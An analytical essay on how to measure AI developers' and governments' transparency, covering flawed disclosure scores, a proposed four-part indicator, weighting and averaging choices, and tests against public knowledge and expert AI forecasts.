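Suppose a government publishes everything it knows about AI and nobody reads it. The government gets a perfect transparency score, but its citizens know no more than before. Wanless and colleagues make the same point about news media, whose availability does not guarantee that anyone consumes them. The unread documents still have some value, since officials may behave better if someone might read them and historians or courts may need them later, but much less than the score suggests.

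The public can understand a company well even if it is secretive. Anthropic and OpenAI employees, for example, told Axios about debates that neither company had announced. Similarly, exiled journalists from Myanmar report news that local media there would not cover, so someone who looked only at local outlets would underestimate what people can find out. A company that relies on leaks to inform the public deserves a low transparency score, but that score would understate what the public knows.

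Disclosure often rises after a scandal. OpenAI's detailed report on the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, gave the public a lot of information but would not exist without the break-in. A yearly score could therefore peak just after a serious failure. That peak isn't entirely misleading, since admitting and explaining a failure is a form of correction. To find out whether anything has lastingly improved, researchers could check whether the company still discloses as much a year later, when fewer people are watching, and whether it has become more open about unrelated subjects.

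A transparency score is most seriously misleading when a state publishes a great deal but punishes criticism. People can see the evidence but can't safely say that the government has misread it. A survey may not reveal the problem, because frightened people may give the interviewer the official answer.

Official statistics may not help either. Wanless and colleagues propose counting how often authorities intercept private communications, but they note that the United States, France and Canada publish such figures, while Singapore and India do not. Anyone who treated missing figures as zero would conclude that the more open governments were more intrusive. A better test would be whether people who have publicly contradicted an official claim still have their jobs and their freedom.

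### A better indicator

A better indicator would combine four components, each of which someone could try to game:

| Component | What to count | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of key decisions for which the organisation published its reasons and evidence | Announce many harmless decisions |
| Timeliness | The share of disclosures that came early enough for people to object or protect themselves | Publish something vague early and the details late |
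| Verification | The share of important claims that an independent outsider checked | Invite checks only of easy claims |
| Use | Citations in hearings, corrected claims and changed decisions | Have lobbyists cite the company's own reports |

Gaming all four is harder than gaming any one of them. A developer can write a longer system card by itself, but it needs an outsider to check its claims and can't easily make a hostile legislator cite them. Signs of use also help show where the process fails. If coverage, timeliness and verification all improve for three years and nobody uses the information, the problem probably isn't a lack of disclosure.

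Coverage is difficult to calculate because outsiders don't know how many key decisions there were. Mushkani's index handles missing evidence sensibly. It reports one score that counts unknown items as zero, another that ignores them, and a third that assumes the best about them. For example, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 on the items with evidence, which were about 40% of the total. If we ignore how the index groups its items, the full range would be roughly 0.13 to 0.73. Anthropic scored 0.20 with evidence on about 28% of the items, for a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap so much that the evidence doesn't show which company has the better practices.

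Other indices could also adopt Mushkani's rules about what earns credit. Evidence must be public and dated, and must concern something that changes procedures, authority or obligations. For instance, a public consultation earns credit only if the organisation publishes what it did with the responses. Companies don't lose points for disclosing incidents, which removes one reason to hide them.

Corrected claims are a good sign that published material is being used, because they show that someone read it closely and that its publisher listened. In one small example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts in LEAP, its regular survey on AI, what share of the panel would say by 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed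 the wording after a reader's critique. The reader could find the mistake only because the institute had published the question.

A small number of corrections could mean either few errors or few competent readers. Two independent reviewers can help determine which. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a report, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about 5 remain. If both tend to notice the same obvious errors, the true total is higher. The indicator could then use the share of errors that the publisher corrected instead of the number of corrections.

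### Weights and sensitivity tests

Someone still has to decide whether and how to combine the four components. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgements. Equal weights are value judgements too, and weighting every question equally can weight the components unequally. If an index has thirty questions about coverage and three about use, and every question earns one point, coverage has ten times the weight of use.

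The method of averaging matters as much as the weights. In the usual arithmetic average, a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another. In a geometric average, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, a very low score does much more damage. Take two invented societies:

| | Coverage | Timeliness | Verification | Use | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
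|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Society B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Society A publishes almost everything, but hardly anyone uses it. It ranks higher under the first method and lower under the second. The geometric average is the better choice because excellent disclosure can't make up for having almost no readers. The geometric average also gives a society more reason to work on its weakest component. Mushkani suggests a simpler safeguard for buyers of AI systems, who could require a minimum score on each part of the index as well as a minimum total.

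A sensitivity test shows how much a result depends on such choices. With the arithmetic average, society A stays ahead as long as use has less than 37.5% of the weight and the other three components share the rest equally. Reasonable people could choose 25% or 50%, so the index shouldn't rank either society first. The OECD recommends testing the other choices too, such as which questions to include and how to fill in missing data, and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each country.

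An index can also count the same thing twice. If a developer adds an evaluator's findings to its system card, its scores for coverage and verification may both rise. Researchers can use statistics to identify such overlaps, but they still have to judge what to do about them. The OECD gives the example of two measures of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but one can still argue that they measure different things and both deserve full weight.

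Transparency scores may not mean the same thing everywhere. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines an index that rates companies by counting words. Researchers had treated its totals as comparable between firms, sectors and years, but the statistical model this requires doesn't fully hold. A count of disclosures could have the same problem. To protect itself in court, a company in a country with strict liability laws might write longer reports than an equally open company elsewhere.

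### Comparing the score with what people know

The indicator needs to be tested against a separate measure, such as how accurate people's beliefs about AI are. The OECD's handbook advises removing any overlap between the two before comparing them. If the indicator included a survey of public knowledge, for example, it would automatically correlate with that survey. The handbook also shows the limits of this method, using a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement. Among OECD members, the index accounted for 47% of the variation in income per person, but this doesn't establish whether technology makes countries rich or wealth lets them buy more technology. A correlation between transparency and public knowledge would be just as ambiguous.

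A survey could ask the public and legislators the same factual questions, such as whether California requires independent audits of AI developers (it doesn't). Researchers would have to allow for guessing. If 70% of people answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and those who don't know guess at random, only about 40% know the answer. Asking how confident people are would also be useful, since legislators who realize they don't know the answer can call an expert.

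Illinois' audits start in 2028, so researchers who want to know whether the audits improve public understanding should run their first survey before then.

Forecasts provide another measure, because they can eventually be checked against what happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when different groups expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, when they expected AI to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours, but the public expected slower progress after that. Whether the public's forecasts were less accurate will become clear only as the dates approach.

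The experts have already proved too cautious on an earlier question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a November and December 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and it had found similar underestimates on three other tests.

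This single result is less dramatic than it seems, and the repeated underestimates are stronger evidence. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 15% to 58%, which only just excludes the experts' 14%. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

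Secrecy may not have caused the experts' mistake. The test's earlier scores were public, so the experts could see how well AI systems were doing, yet they expected slower improvement. They may have assumed a steady rate of progress when it was accelerating, or been reluctant to make a prediction that sounded extreme. Secrecy could still have contributed if developers had stronger unreleased models and knew how well they performed. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that transparency worked either, since good forecasters can sometimes infer what a company is hiding.

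The institute's panel includes people from the AI industry, which allows a partial test of whether secrecy was the main problem. If it was, panellists who work at frontier developers should have made smaller errors than equally skilled outsiders. Forecasters could also predict both public test results and developers' internal practices, such as the share of training changes that a person reviews. If developers then began to report the internal figures every quarter, and only the forecasts of those figures improved, disclosure would be the most likely reason.
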